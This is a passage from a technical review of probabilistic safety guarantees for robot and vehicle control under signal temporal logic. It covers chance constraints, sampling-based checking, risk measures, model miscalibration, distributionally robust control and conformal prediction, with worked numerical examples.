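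Their test was a simulated heating system that had to keep a room above a set temperature whenever someone was in it, over 24 half-hour steps with Δ = 0.1. In 200 runs, the controller found a solution at every step and the room never became too cold. From this they calculate, with 95 per cent confidence, that at least 98 per cent of runs have a solution at every step. The system's fans used 80 per cent less energy than under a controller that prepared for the worst case. A room is an easy case, though, because a heating system can build up a reserve of warmth before anyone arrives, whereas a drone between two walls has no such reserve.

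Wang and Gros have a different way to avoid getting stuck. A bad gust may leave the drone where a plan that began with a 0.95 chance of success has only a 0.80 chance, and a controller that insisted on 0.95 would find nothing. Among runs that are still safe, however, the average chance of finishing safely is at least 0.95. So they compare each new plan with the old one instead of with a fixed number:

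chance of success under the new plan ≥ γ × chance of success under the old plan, from the present state

Here γ is at most 1, so keeping the old plan is always allowed. The success probability of the whole mission is at least that of the first plan multiplied by all the γs. If the first plan has a success probability of 0.96 and the target is 0.95, each of 19 later plans can use a γ of 0.99945. After the bad gust, a new plan needs a probability of only 0.7996. If a lucky start raises the old plan's probability to 0.999, the new plan must keep at least 0.998. The controller therefore can't give up this extra safety to fly closer to the wall, as an ordinary receding-horizon controller would.

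Both methods have to plan to the end of the mission every time they plan. This is practical for a 20-second landing, but an hour of driving would require solving a huge optimisation problem with forecasts that nobody has. Wang and Gros leave planning horizons shorter than the mission to future work. Their proof also assumes that the robot knows its state exactly and has a correct model of the disturbances.

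### Between the checks

A controller that checks its plan once a second could approve a path that cuts through the corner of a pillar between two checks. To prevent this, Safaoui and colleagues' 2022 controller calculates how fast the mean and covariance of the robot's state can change, multiplies that rate by the time between checks, and adds the result to the margin, so that every predicate meets its risk limit at every instant.

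The extra margin can be large. In one of their examples, checking every 0.01 seconds required a margin of 0.57 units, although the goal and the obstacle were only one unit apart. When this leaves no valid plan, they suggest dropping the extra margin for a few checks at the start and end of each movement, but the guarantee then doesn't hold for those parts of the movement.

A guarantee at every instant still doesn't give a probability for the whole mission. With the union bound, the mission's allowed failure probability would be split among infinitely many instants, leaving zero for each. In 10,000 simulated runs with noise that had heavier tails than a Gaussian, the robot never hit an obstacle and left the permitted area in 0.3 per cent of runs, although it was allowed a 40 per cent chance of being outside that area at each instant. The runs were much safer than this limit required, largely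 because the margins have to work for any distribution with the given mean and variance. We therefore can't infer much from them about how safe a controller with Gaussian margins would be.

### Putting the probability around the whole formula

The most direct requirement is P(the run satisfies φ) ≥ 1 − Δ, where φ is an ordinary STL formula. It needs no assumption about how the moments are related, because the probability model of the whole run contains that information. (Conformal prediction can also bound the error over an entire trajectory at once, as in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) and *Conformal Data-driven Control of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems under Collaborative Signal Temporal Logic* (2025).)

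The probability that a whole run satisfies the formula can rarely be calculated exactly, but it is easy to estimate by sampling. A program simulates many complete runs, checks each one against the formula, and calculates the fraction that satisfy it. If a truck is certain to cut across, every simulated run contains the crossing, so the estimate for "eventually the truck cuts across" is correctly 1.

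Small risks need many samples. By the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, an estimate is within h of the true probability, with confidence 1 − β, if the number of runs is at least ln(2/β)/(2h²). The bound holds for any true probability, which makes it wasteful when violations are rare. If no run breaks the rule, about 3/Δ runs are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below Δ:

| Δ | Runs needed if none breaks the rule | Runs needed to estimate the risk to within Δ/2 by the general bound |
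|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | about 3,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | about 7.4 million |
| 0.000001 | about 3 million | about 7.4 trillion |

Sampling can also correct a planner that limits risk only at each moment. An engineer could choose a per-moment risk limit ε, simulate the whole mission, including replanning, and lower ε if too many runs break the rule. The resulting safety margins would differ between a fixed ceiling and fresh gusts, as they need to. The final check should use new samples, because an engineer who tries many settings on the same runs is likely to pick one that did well on them only by chance.

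*SENTIL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) presents an open-source tool that estimates such probabilities while a system is running. The paper calls the tool's logic PrSTL and cites Sadigh and Kapoor for it, but gives it a different meaning by applying the probability to a whole formula. For example, P≥0.99(G[0,10](d ≥ d_min)) requires a 99 per cent chance of keeping a safe distance throughout ten seconds. If each of 20 independent moments is safe with probability 0.96, the probability that all of them are safe is 0.44. "Always safe" is then true in Sadigh and Kapoor's logic with ε = 0.05, but "always safe with probability at least 0.95" is false in SENTIL.

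SENTIL compares sensor readings with known true values and fits a distribution to the errors. When a new reading arrives, it draws possible true signals from that distribution, computes the robustness of the formula for each, and reports the share with positive robustness together with a confidence interval. The fitting step pools all the errors without recording their order, so it can't capture whether one error tends to follow another. A sensor that reads half a metre too far for an entire flight would look the same as one whose errors change at every reading. SENTIL would then compute a probability for the whole formula while still treating the moments as independent.

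For very rare events, SENTIL uses importance splitting. It copies and continues the simulated runs that come within, say, three metres of another car, then does the same for those that come within two metres, and so on. If a tenth of the runs pass each of seven levels, the probability of a collision is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million, and a few thousand runs per level can estimate it. Quansah and Bonnah report that estimating a risk of this size with importance splitting took 8.3 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 4,200 seconds for ordinary sampling on a central processor.

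The speed-ups they claim differ from one part of the paper to another, so the measured times are a better guide. When it checked ordinary STL formulas on recorded signals of 100,000 points, SENTIL took 8 to 17 milliseconds, and RTAMT, a widely used monitor, took 280 to 941. They also compared it with UPPAAL-SMC, an established tool for estimating probabilities by simulation, using 100,000 samples for each task:

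| Simulated system | UPPAAL-SMC | SENTIL, central processor | SENTIL, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine fuel control | 101.65 s | 4.07 s | 0.66 s |
| Biodiesel reactor | 854.12 s | 27.08 s | 0.29 s |
| Chain of queues | 0.09 s | 1.21 s | 0.29 s |

SENTIL has also run on a real car. During a two-hour, 87-kilometre drive, a Raspberry Pi 4, which costs about $55, checked 60 formulas 85 times a second. The slowest of the 612,000 rounds took 11.09 milliseconds, just under the limit of 11.76. SENTIL flagged 23 violations, three of them because the collision risk was too high in dense merging traffic. The drive showed that a cheap computer can run the checks fast enough, but confirming that the stated collision probabilities were right would require comparing them with what happened over many drives.

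In a separate test in the driving simulator CARLA, the car had to have at least a 99 per cent chance of avoiding a collision over the next ten seconds. At a busy junction the estimate fell to 94 per cent while the car was still within its lane limits, so the system slowed it down. This is useful as a warning, but a probability around a formula covers only that formula's time span, so the original problem returns on a larger scale. The drive lasted 15 minutes, or 90 windows of ten seconds. If each window had a 99 per cent chance of being collision-free, independently of the others, the chance of completing the drive without a collision would be 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

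### How badly the run breaks the rule

Farahani and colleagues point out that a run's robustness is a random number because it depends on random disturbances. The mission-level probability is the probability that this number is positive. Their controller is also designed to maximise the average robustness, but the average can be high even if a few runs fail badly.

Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues instead apply a risk measure to the robustness of the whole formula, with the sign reversed so that a violation counts as a positive loss. Suppose two controllers each fly 100 simulated missions under a rule about distance, and each breaks the rule twice. Conditional Value-at-Risk at 5 per cent is the average loss over the worst five runs:

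| Controller | Five lowest robustness values | Conditional Value-at-Risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.05, −0.02, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.06 m | −0.01 m |
| B | −0.90, −0.60, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.06 m | 0.27 m |

Both controllers keep to the rule in 98 per cent of runs, but a limit of zero on Conditional Value-at-Risk accepts only A.

Whether a risk measure gives a result for the whole mission depends on whether the calculation takes the risk or the minimum over time first. Han and colleagues compute a Value-at-Risk margin for each predicate at each moment and then take the smallest. Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues take the smallest margin within each run and then compute the risk across runs. Suppose a drone has an average margin of 0.5 metres at each of 20 moments, with independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation 0.25 metres. At the 5 per cent level, the first calculation gives a margin of 0.09 metres,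 so the plan passes. The second gives −0.20 metres, so the plan fails. If the same error applies at every moment, both give 0.09 metres.

The risk of the robustness also has limits. For an "always" rule, robustness depends only on the worst moment, so a drone that spends one second 30 centimetres too close to a person scores the same as one that spends 20 seconds there. If a formula combines distances with speeds, the result also depends on how the engineer scales them. With 100 runs, the 5 per cent tail contains only five runs, so a single unusual run can determine whether the controller passes.

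## What is the stated probability worth when the learned model is wrong?

A PrSTL controller keeps the probability of violating each predicate below ε, but it calculates that probability from the learned model. How often the robot actually breaks the rule depends on real winds, walls and drivers. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) notes that when a model of motion is learned, a region that holds 90 per cent of the predicted probability may not hold 90 per cent of the true future states. Tumova and colleagues likewise count perfect models of the robot and its surroundings among the assumptions that fail in practice.

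The model and the world can differ for several reasons:

- The prior or the type of model is wrong. A classifier that can only draw flat boundaries will misplace a curved ceiling, however much data it gets.
- Real errors have heavier tails than the Gaussian that approximates them.
- A neural network is overconfident and predicts too small a spread.
- The conditions have changed since someone collected the data, which is called distribution shift. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) creates such a shift on purpose, by calibrating a forecaster on cars that drive straight and testing it on cars that turn.

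### How much damage an error does

Suppose a drone flies at the smallest distance from a wall that its rule allows, and the real standard deviation of its position is twice the stated one. A 5 per cent limit on the probability of a violation gives a margin of 1.645 stated standard deviations, which is 0.82 real ones. The real probability is then 1 − Φ(0.82), or 21 per cent. The table repeats this calculation for stricter limits and for two other errors.

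| Stated limit | Real standard deviation is double | Mean is wrong by one standard deviation, towards the wall | Mean and standard deviation are right, but the tails are heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 26% | 3.3% |
| 0.25% | 8.0% | 3.5% | 0.83% |
| 0.005% | 2.6% | 0.19% | 0.33% |

When a model understates uncertainty, the true risk exceeds stricter limits by a larger factor. If the real standard deviation is double the stated one, the true risk is four times a 5 per cent limit and more than 500 times a 0.005 per cent limit. Dividing a mission risk of 5 per cent equally among 20 steps gives a limit of 0.25 per cent for each. With independent gusts of twice the stated size, the drone would break the rule on 81 per cent of flights.

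The last column uses a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to have the stated standard deviation. At the 5 per cent limit, the drone's risk is below the limit, but at 0.005 per cent it is 67 times the limit. An engineer who tested this model only at 5 per cent would conclude that it was cautious.

A smaller ε can compensate for a known error. If the real standard deviation is double the model's, an ε of 0.0005 gives a real violation probability of 5 per cent. But an engineer who knew the size of the error would correct the standard deviation instead.

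### Why calibration on average isn't enough

If a predictor is calibrated, the robot has enough clearance on 95 per cent of all the occasions when the predictor gives a 95 per cent chance of it.

Calibration holds only on average, so it can hide large errors that cancel out. Suppose a predictor gives every path a collision risk of 5 per cent. The real risk is 1 per cent on open ground and 41 per cent in narrow gaps, and a tenth of all paths go through gaps. The predictor is perfectly calibrated, since 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.05. However, a planner that favours short paths will favour the gaps, because their predicted risk is no higher than that of open ground. If 80 per cent of its chosen paths go through gaps, it will collide 33 per cent of the time. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) give the general result that acting on a calibrated predictor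 is generally optimal only on average, and that such a predictor may carry no information about the case at hand.

Choosing the plan that looks best also introduces an error, known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten paths each have a real collision risk of 5 per cent, and the model's estimate for each is independently either 1 or 9 per cent, with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average. But the planner picks the path with the lowest estimate, and 99.9 per cent of the time that estimate is 1 per cent. *SAFER* (2026) applies this result to planning for self-driving cars, where searching for the best plan steers the planner towards manoeuvres whose value the model overestimates, typically those missing from the training data. It proposes staging failures for the model to learn from, and continuing to refine the model on the situations that the planner's choices lead to.

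It is less clear how serious this is in practice. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners' predicted returns with the returns they received in simulation. All of the planners overestimated their return by nearly the same amount (2.05 to 2.19 with a ten-step horizon). The paper found no evidence that a planner combining gradients with sampling exploited the model's errors more than sampling alone. It attributes the overestimates to the way the model learned to value states, so a more powerful search doesn't necessarily make them larger.

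An engineer could ask for forecasts that are calibrated for the decisions they inform. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) studies decision calibration, which roughly means that forecasts are right on average over the cases that lead to each decision. With this property, acting as if the forecasts were correct is the best policy in a worst-case sense, just as it is with full calibration. In the example of the gaps, the stated 5 per cent would have to be right on average over the paths the planner chooses. Checking this requires data from those choices, which change whenever the planner does.

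### How well calibrated are current predictors?

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, measured the calibration of a camera-based detector and a lidar-based detector on the nuScenes street recordings. They sorted the detections into 25 groups by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of detections that were real. The calibration error is the average gap between these two numbers. They then repeated the test on recordings with ten kinds of artificial corruption, such as snow.

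| Detector | Normal recordings | Normal, after correction | Corrupted recordings | Corrupted, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 8.6% | 3.0% | 13.0% | 7.4% |
| Lidar | 15.5% | 1.9% | 22.5% | 7.1% |

The correction, isotonic regression, replaces each confidence score with the frequency observed at that score, separately for each class of object. It helps even on corrupted recordings, but the remaining error is two to four times as large as on normal ones. Beemelmanns and colleagues' own method, which also accounts for how unfamiliar an object is to the network, reduces the errors on corrupted recordings only slightly further, to 7.2 and 6.9 per cent.

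These figures cover only the objects that the detectors reported, so a missed pedestrian adds nothing to the error. This gap is serious because *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that changed conditions hurt detectors mainly by making them miss objects. Recalibration can correct the confidence scores, but it can't restore information that the network has lost, so accuracy can still fall. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) measured how well a network could tell safe situations from unsafe ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.944 in familiar conditions and 0.676 in the dark.

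Forecasts of people's movements have a different flaw. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, tested how often pedestrians ended up inside the regions that a forecaster predicted. These are the averages over four sets of recordings for Social-LSTM, a neural network that predicts a Gaussian for each future position:

| Region | Should contain | Contains, standard training | Contains, new training method |
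|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 39% | 54% | 48% |
| Two standard deviations | 86% | 78% | 83% |
| Three standard deviations | 99% | 89% | 94% |

The standard forecast's central regions are too wide and its outer regions are too narrow. Safety margins depend on the outer regions, and pedestrians left the 99 per cent region eleven times as often as they should have. The new method trains the network to match the expected percentages for all the regions, which helps, but pedestrians still leave the outer region six times as often as they should. Calibration also got worse on unfamiliar scenes. A newer forecaster's average gap between expected and observed percentages rose from 0.109 to 0.196 when the test scene was missing from the training data.

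Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues then placed a simulated robot among the recorded pedestrians. They compared the two training methods 16 times, once for each combination of four forecasters and four scenes. The new method led to more successful runs in ten comparisons, fewer in five and the same number in one. In one scene, the newer forecaster's average position error almost tripled, from 1.14 to 3.25 metres, yet collisions dropped from about nine to four in 44 runs. Realistic uncertainty estimates can apparently help a planner more than accurate position forecasts, although 44 runs are too few to say how much more.

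### When more uncertainty makes a robot bolder

If models tend to be overconfident, an engineer might simply enlarge every stated uncertainty. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, found that this can backfire. They simulated a small wheeled robot in a corridor full of pedestrians and deliberately gave its planner the wrong uncertainties. A collision meant coming within 0.8 metres of a person. These are the results for the most crowded scene:

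| Stated uncertainty about pedestrians | Stated uncertainty about the robot's position | Predicted risk per time step | Time steps in collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Too small | 0.09% | 4.8% | 88% |
| Too small | Too large | 0.04% | 5.3% | 47% |
| Too large | Too small | 1.59% | 4.1% | 95% |
| Too large | Too large | 0.76% | 4.8% | 67% |

Collisions were more than 50 times as frequent as predicted when both uncertainties were too small. When Serfling and colleagues enlarged only the uncertainty about pedestrians, the robot was slow but successful. When they enlarged both, the predicted risk halved, and the robot sped up and failed more often.

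Probability dilution occurs when greater uncertainty about a pedestrian's position lowers the calculated collision risk, so a robot that has nearly lost track of someone may drive as if that person were far away. Suppose a robot wants to pass a point 2 metres from a pedestrian's estimated position, and a collision means that the two come within 0.8 metres of each other both lengthways and sideways. If the standard deviation of the pedestrian's position is 0.5 metres in each direction, the collision risk is 0.7 per cent. With a standard deviation of 1 metre, the risk is 6.5 per cent, so a 5 per cent limit on collision risk forbids the path. With a standard deviation of 4 metres, the risk falls to 2.2 per cent because the pedestrian could be almost anywhere, and the limit allows the path again.

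The cone constraints of PrSTL avoid dilution because a larger standard deviation always increases their margin when ε is below 0.5. Dilution can occur when the rule gives the probability of being inside a small region, as most collision estimates do.

Only part of the gap between predicted and observed risk in this experiment comes from wrong uncertainties. The printed formula measures risk over a square 0.8 metres wide, but the area within 0.8 metres of a person is about three times as large. The paper also defines its safety limit as a 5 per cent collision probability, but the printed planning rule rejects a path only if that probability exceeds 95 per cent. If the program followed the printed rule, the limit hardly ever took effect, and only the objective's penalty for risk kept the robot away from people.

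### A bound that survives any error

One guarantee holds however the model is wrong. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

If the model and the world differ by at most η in total variation, their probabilities of breaking the rule differ by at most η, so a violation probability stated as at most ε is really at most ε + η. The same argument works for a whole run, with Δ in place of ε and η measured between distributions over entire runs. That η can be much larger because small errors accumulate. If the model is wrong by 0.01 at each of 20 steps, the bound on the difference over the run is 0.2.

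The bound is often loose. Two Gaussians with the same mean, one with twice the standard deviation of the other, are 0.32 apart, so the bound for a 5 per cent limit is 37 per cent, although the real risk is 21 per cent. Choosing a stricter ε doesn't reduce η, so guaranteeing a risk of one in a million requires a model that is accurate to about one in a million on every event that matters.

Engineers cannot calculate η directly from the data. A Gaussian gives zero probability to any finite set of points, so its total variation distance from the recorded samples is always 1, even if the samples came from that Gaussian. Estimating η requires extra assumptions, such as how smooth the real distribution is. Rare events also make η hard to estimate. If the model leaves out a kind of gust that occurs once in a thousand seconds, η is at least 0.001, but an engineer needs about 3,000 independent seconds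 of data for a 95 per cent chance of recording even one such gust.

### Guarding against a set of distributions

A controller can satisfy the chance constraint for every distribution in an ambiguity set instead of trusting one distribution. The simplest such set contains all distributions with a given mean and variance, which leads to the very large margins that Safaoui and colleagues used. *Distributionally robust two-stage model predictive control* (2026) adds that such sets need precise estimates of the mean and variance, which must stay constant over time.

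Many recent controllers use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Moving every possible position of a wall by 10 centimetres gives a distance of 0.1 metres, and so does moving 1 per cent of the probability by 10 metres. A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution within a chosen distance r of the recorded samples. Unlike in total variation, gusts of 3.00 and 3.01 metres per second are close together in this distance, so a smooth distribution can lie close to a finite set of samples. According to *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025), the ball also reflects more of the information in the data than the mean and variance do.

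The controller can't check infinitely many distributions one by one, so it rewrites the constraint. Let L be the amount by which the robot breaks the rule, and w₁ to w_M the recorded disturbances:

1. Replace the chance constraint with CVaR_ε(L) ≤ 0, which is at least as strict.
2. Require this for the worst distribution in the ball. Conditional Value-at-Risk is built from an average, so the task is to find the largest average of some function f over the ball.
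3. That largest average equals the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of λr + (1/M) Σ max_w [f(w) − λ|w − w_i|]. Each recorded disturbance w_i moves to the point w that does the most harm, at a price of λ for each unit of distance.
4. If one metre of error costs one metre of clearance, the condition becomes: CVaR_ε(L) on the samples + r/ε ≤ 0.

The term r/ε arises because, in the worst distribution, the fraction ε of samples nearest the wall moves r/ε closer to it and the rest stay where they are, so the average move is r. With a radius of only 1 centimetre, this adds 20 centimetres to the margin at ε = 0.05 and 4 metres at ε = 0.0025. Dividing a mission's risk among many steps makes ε small at each step, so a Wasserstein ball then requires very large margins.

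### What distributional robustness does for STL

In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Control for Interacting Agents under Logical Constraints*, Bahari Kordabad, Vlahakis and colleagues (2025) apply the constraint to the robustness of a whole STL formula, so they do not have to divide the risk. They compare two methods. The first uses Conditional Value-at-Risk, as in the steps above. The second relies on concentration of measure, the tendency of some random quantities to stay close to their average, and requires the average robustness to exceed a margin.

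For a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1 and ε = 0.05, the Conditional Value-at-Risk method needs a margin of 2.06 + 20r. The concentration method needs 2.45 + r, so it is less cautious when r is above about 0.02. But to use it, the engineer must know how strongly the real disturbances concentrate around their average. That is an assumption about the tails, and engineers use an ambiguity set in large part because they are uncertain about the tails.

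Their theorem also gives a radius large enough for the ball to contain the real distribution with a chosen confidence. For large M, this radius shrinks in proportion to M^(−1/D), where D is the number of disturbance values in the whole plan (or 2, if that is larger). With a single disturbance value, four times as much data halves the radius. A plan with 20 steps and two disturbance values per step has D = 40, so halving the radius takes 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times as much data. The formula contains constants that depend on the tails of the unknown distribution. In practice, engineers are likely to choose the radius by trial and error, which gives up the formal guarantee.

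In the main simulation, a robot had to reach a target within 20 steps and always avoid another moving agent, with probability at least 0.9. Bahari Kordabad and colleagues ran each controller 200 times, so up to 20 failures would match the target:

| Method | Failures using the samples alone | Failures using a Wasserstein ball |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of measure | 20 | 14 |
| Conditional Value-at-Risk | 14 | 12 |

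All four controllers met the target, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The more cautious plans needed more control effort. The test disturbances came from the same Gaussian as the samples, so the experiment shows that the method can produce a plan for an STL task, but not that the ball protects a robot when conditions change.

The guarantee depends on the real distribution lying inside the ball, which *Distributionally robust two-stage model predictive control* calls a "fundamental postulate" of the approach. The sample-size formula supports this assumption only if the samples come from the conditions in which the robot will operate. To cover a change in the weather, an engineer has to guess how large the change will be and enlarge the ball to match. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) reduces the guesswork for the robot's own motion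 by using an adaptive controller that keeps the real motion close to the model's and certifies a radius during operation. The radius for the surroundings still comes from samples.

Using a ball can also make the controller cautious about the wrong changes. Wu, Ning and Shi (2025) point out in *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* that the usual ball treats changes in all directions as equally important. For a drone beside a wall, a change in the wind along the wall hardly matters. Wu and colleagues learn from the controller's performance which directions matter, and adjust the radius so that the statistical guarantee still holds. Their method outperformed standard ones on a numerical example and an inventory problem, but they didn't test it on a robot or with temporal logic.

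### Guarding against every plausible hypothesis

A Bayesian robot's predictive distribution averages over hypotheses, so an unlikely hypothesis that predicts danger has little influence. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system should instead judge risk by the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible.

Suppose a drone considers three kinds of weather:

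| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | Probability that the plan breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Breeze | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Gale | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The average violation probability is 0.02, so the plan passes a 5 per cent limit. Bengio and colleagues rank the hypotheses by posterior probability and keep each one whose probability is at least c times the combined probability of that hypothesis and those ranked above it. With c = 0.01, all three hypotheses are kept, and the plan is rejected because of its risk in a gale. With c = 0.05, the gale hypothesis is excluded, and the highest remaining risk is 0.02.

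Their theorem guarantees that if c is less than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis stays on the list forever. The highest risk on the list is then never below the real risk. The proof shows that the inverse of the true hypothesis's posterior probability doesn't increase on average, so it is unlikely ever to become very large. The theorem doesn't require independent data, which suits a robot whose actions affect what it observes next.

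If each kind of weather has a prior probability of one third, c = 0.01 gives a guarantee with about 97 per cent confidence, and c = 0.05 gives one with only 85 per cent. With a thousand equally likely hypotheses, 95 per cent confidence would require c to be below 0.00005. The list would then include very unlikely hypotheses, and one of them would probably rule out almost any plan.

Bengio and colleagues tested the pessimistic rule on a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chose one of ten options, and any reward above a threshold ended the game in an explosion. With a very small c, the rule rejected almost every option. With c close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as the ordinary Bayesian average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment gives little reason to prefer the pessimistic rule in practice, although the average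 has no comparable guarantee.

The theorem gives no protection if the truth isn't among the hypotheses. With independent data, the posterior then settles on the hypotheses closest to the truth in relative entropy, which measures how well they predict the data, but these can still be badly wrong about the danger. Suppose a drone's model includes only Gaussian gusts, with a standard deviation of 1, 2 or 3, but the real gusts have heavy tails and a standard deviation of 1. As data arrive, almost all the posterior probability moves to the narrowest Gaussian and away from the two wider ones, which would have kept the drone farther from the wall. With a risk limit of 0.005 per cent, the real risk is then 67 times the limit. Fisac and colleagues' method of estimating confidence in a model of human motion has a similar weakness, since it can widen a forecast but can't add a kind of behaviour missing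 from the model.

### Preparing for the worst case

An engineer can also plan with a known bound on disturbances instead of probabilities. If every disturbance stays within the bound, and the plan satisfies the formula for all such disturbances, the robot never violates the formula. There is no calibration to check, and no risk that adds up over a long mission. This approach is attractive when the bound follows from physics, such as the top speed of a motor, or when there is too little data to estimate a distribution.

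The drawback is that there may be no plan that works in every case. In the 3.4-metre corridor from the earlier example, the drone can drift 0.7 metres to either side of the middle, and each metre per second of gust pushes it 0.2 metres sideways. A gust bound of 3 metres per second leaves a band 20 centimetres wide, and a bound of 4 leaves no allowed position.

But the lower bound may be false. If the gusts are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, at least one of 20 independent gusts exceeds 3 metres per second on about 5 per cent of flights, and the guarantee doesn't cover those flights. The bound is also a model, and choosing it involves the same trade-off as choosing ε, but without a stated probability of being wrong.

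Worst-case planning is harder still around people. An oncoming driver could swerve across the centre line at any moment, so a car that had to be safe against every possible manoeuvre could never use a two-lane road. A planner needs some limit on what other drivers will do, which has to come from data or from assuming that they obey the rules.

Bahari Kordabad and colleagues combine the two approaches. They use probabilities for the robot's own disturbances, for which they have samples, and a fixed bound for the part of the other agent's motion that their model doesn't explain. For every behaviour within that bound, the robot must satisfy the formula with probability at least 1 − ε. They considered a stricter version, in which the robot must satisfy the formula for all behaviours under the same set of disturbances, which has probability 1 − ε, but set it aside because there might be no valid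 plan.

The choice matters if the other agent can react to the robot's disturbances. Suppose another driver's swerve to the left would cause a collision in one tenth of all gusts, and a swerve to the right would cause one in a different tenth. If the driver picks either direction in advance, the robot stays safe with probability 0.9. If the driver instead swerves left in the first tenth and right in the second, that probability falls to 0.8, but the plan still satisfies the weaker requirement.

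## Can measured past errors replace trust in the model's own probabilities?

An ambiguity set protects a robot only if an engineer correctly guesses how wrong the model could be. Conformal prediction replaces this guess with a measurement. The engineer tests the predictor on recorded runs, calculates its error in each, and chooses a safety margin that would have covered most of those errors. Under one assumption about the data, the margin also has a chosen probability of covering the error in a new run, even if the predictor is a neural network whose predicted probabilities are badly wrong.

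### Ranking past errors

Suppose a neural network predicts where a pedestrian will be in five seconds, and the allowed violation probability for a run is Δ = 0.05. Conformal prediction sets the margin in four steps:

1. Collect K runs that played no part in training the network. Statisticians call these calibration runs.
2. Give each run a score that is larger when the prediction was worse, such as the distance between the predicted and actual positions.
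3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the score at position (K + 1)(1 − Δ), rounded up. This score, C, is the error bound for the next run.

With 99 runs, 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the method uses the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 metres, the robot plans as if the pedestrian could be anywhere within 0.8 metres of the predicted position.

The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that the old runs and the new one could come in any order without changing their joint distribution. Add the new run's score to the other 99. Since no order is more likely than another, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is within the bound exactly when it is one of the 95 smallest, which has probability 0.95. (Ties can only raise this probability.)

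The argument holds regardless of how the predictor works. A poor predictor makes larger errors and so gets a wider margin, but the margin covers the error just as often.

The sample size here is the number of runs. A ten-minute recording at ten frames a second contains 6,000 prediction errors, but neighbouring errors are nearly identical, so an engineer can't count them as 6,000 exchangeable cases. With Δ = 0.05 and 18 runs, the bound should be the score at position 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, rounded up to 19. There is no 19th score, so the bound is infinite. With 19 runs, it is the largest score. In general, the number of runs K must be at least (1 − Δ)/Δ.

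### Two ways to bound an STL formula

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) applies this method to monitoring. Partway through a run, a neural network predicts the remaining states, and the monitor estimates whether the whole run will satisfy an STL formula.

The direct method bounds the error in the formula's robustness. Each calibration run's score is the robustness of the predicted run minus that of the actual run, so it is positive when the prediction was too optimistic. If C is 0.3 metres, a run with a predicted robustness of 0.5 metres has a lower bound of 0.2, and the monitor approves it. If the predicted robustness were 0.25 metres, the lower bound would be −0.05 and the monitor could not approve the run.

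Their indirect method starts from the predicted states:

1. Around each predicted state, draw a ball whose radius is the error bound for that time.
2. For each predicate, find its lowest value anywhere in the ball. For a rule about distance, this is the predicted value minus the radius.
3. Combine these lowest values with STL's usual minimum and maximum rules.

If every actual state lies inside its ball, no predicate's value can be lower than its calculated worst case. Robustness is computed from these values using minimums and maximums, which never decrease when an input increases, so the robustness of the actual run can't be lower than the calculated value. Negation would reverse the inequality, so an engineer first has to rewrite the formula without negations, for example by changing "not closer than one metre" to "at least one metre away".

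The indirect method shows which predicate might fail and when, while the direct method gives only one number for the whole formula. Both can keep the same neural network when the formula changes, but the direct method needs new scores.

The indirect method is difficult because its bounds must hold at all predicted times together. To ensure this, Lindemann and colleagues use the union bound and divide Δ equally among the times. For 20 steps and Δ = 0.05, each step gets 0.0025, and the minimum number of calibration runs rises from 19 to 399.

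Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction*, avoid this division by giving each run a single score, its largest scaled error:

R = max over times t and agents i of (prediction error for agent i at time t) / σ_{t,i}

Here σ_{t,i} is the largest error for that agent and time in the training data. The scaling matters because forecasts are less accurate further ahead. Suppose σ is 0.2 metres for a forecast one second ahead and 3 metres for one 20 seconds ahead. If C is 0.9, the margins are 0.18 and 2.7 metres. Without scaling, the errors at 20 seconds would determine the score, and the robot would need a margin of nearly 3 metres even one second ahead.

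Since each run has only one score, 19 calibration runs are enough for all 20 steps, even with five pedestrians. Separate bounds for each step and pedestrian would need 1,999 runs. These minimums don't include the training runs that supply σ.

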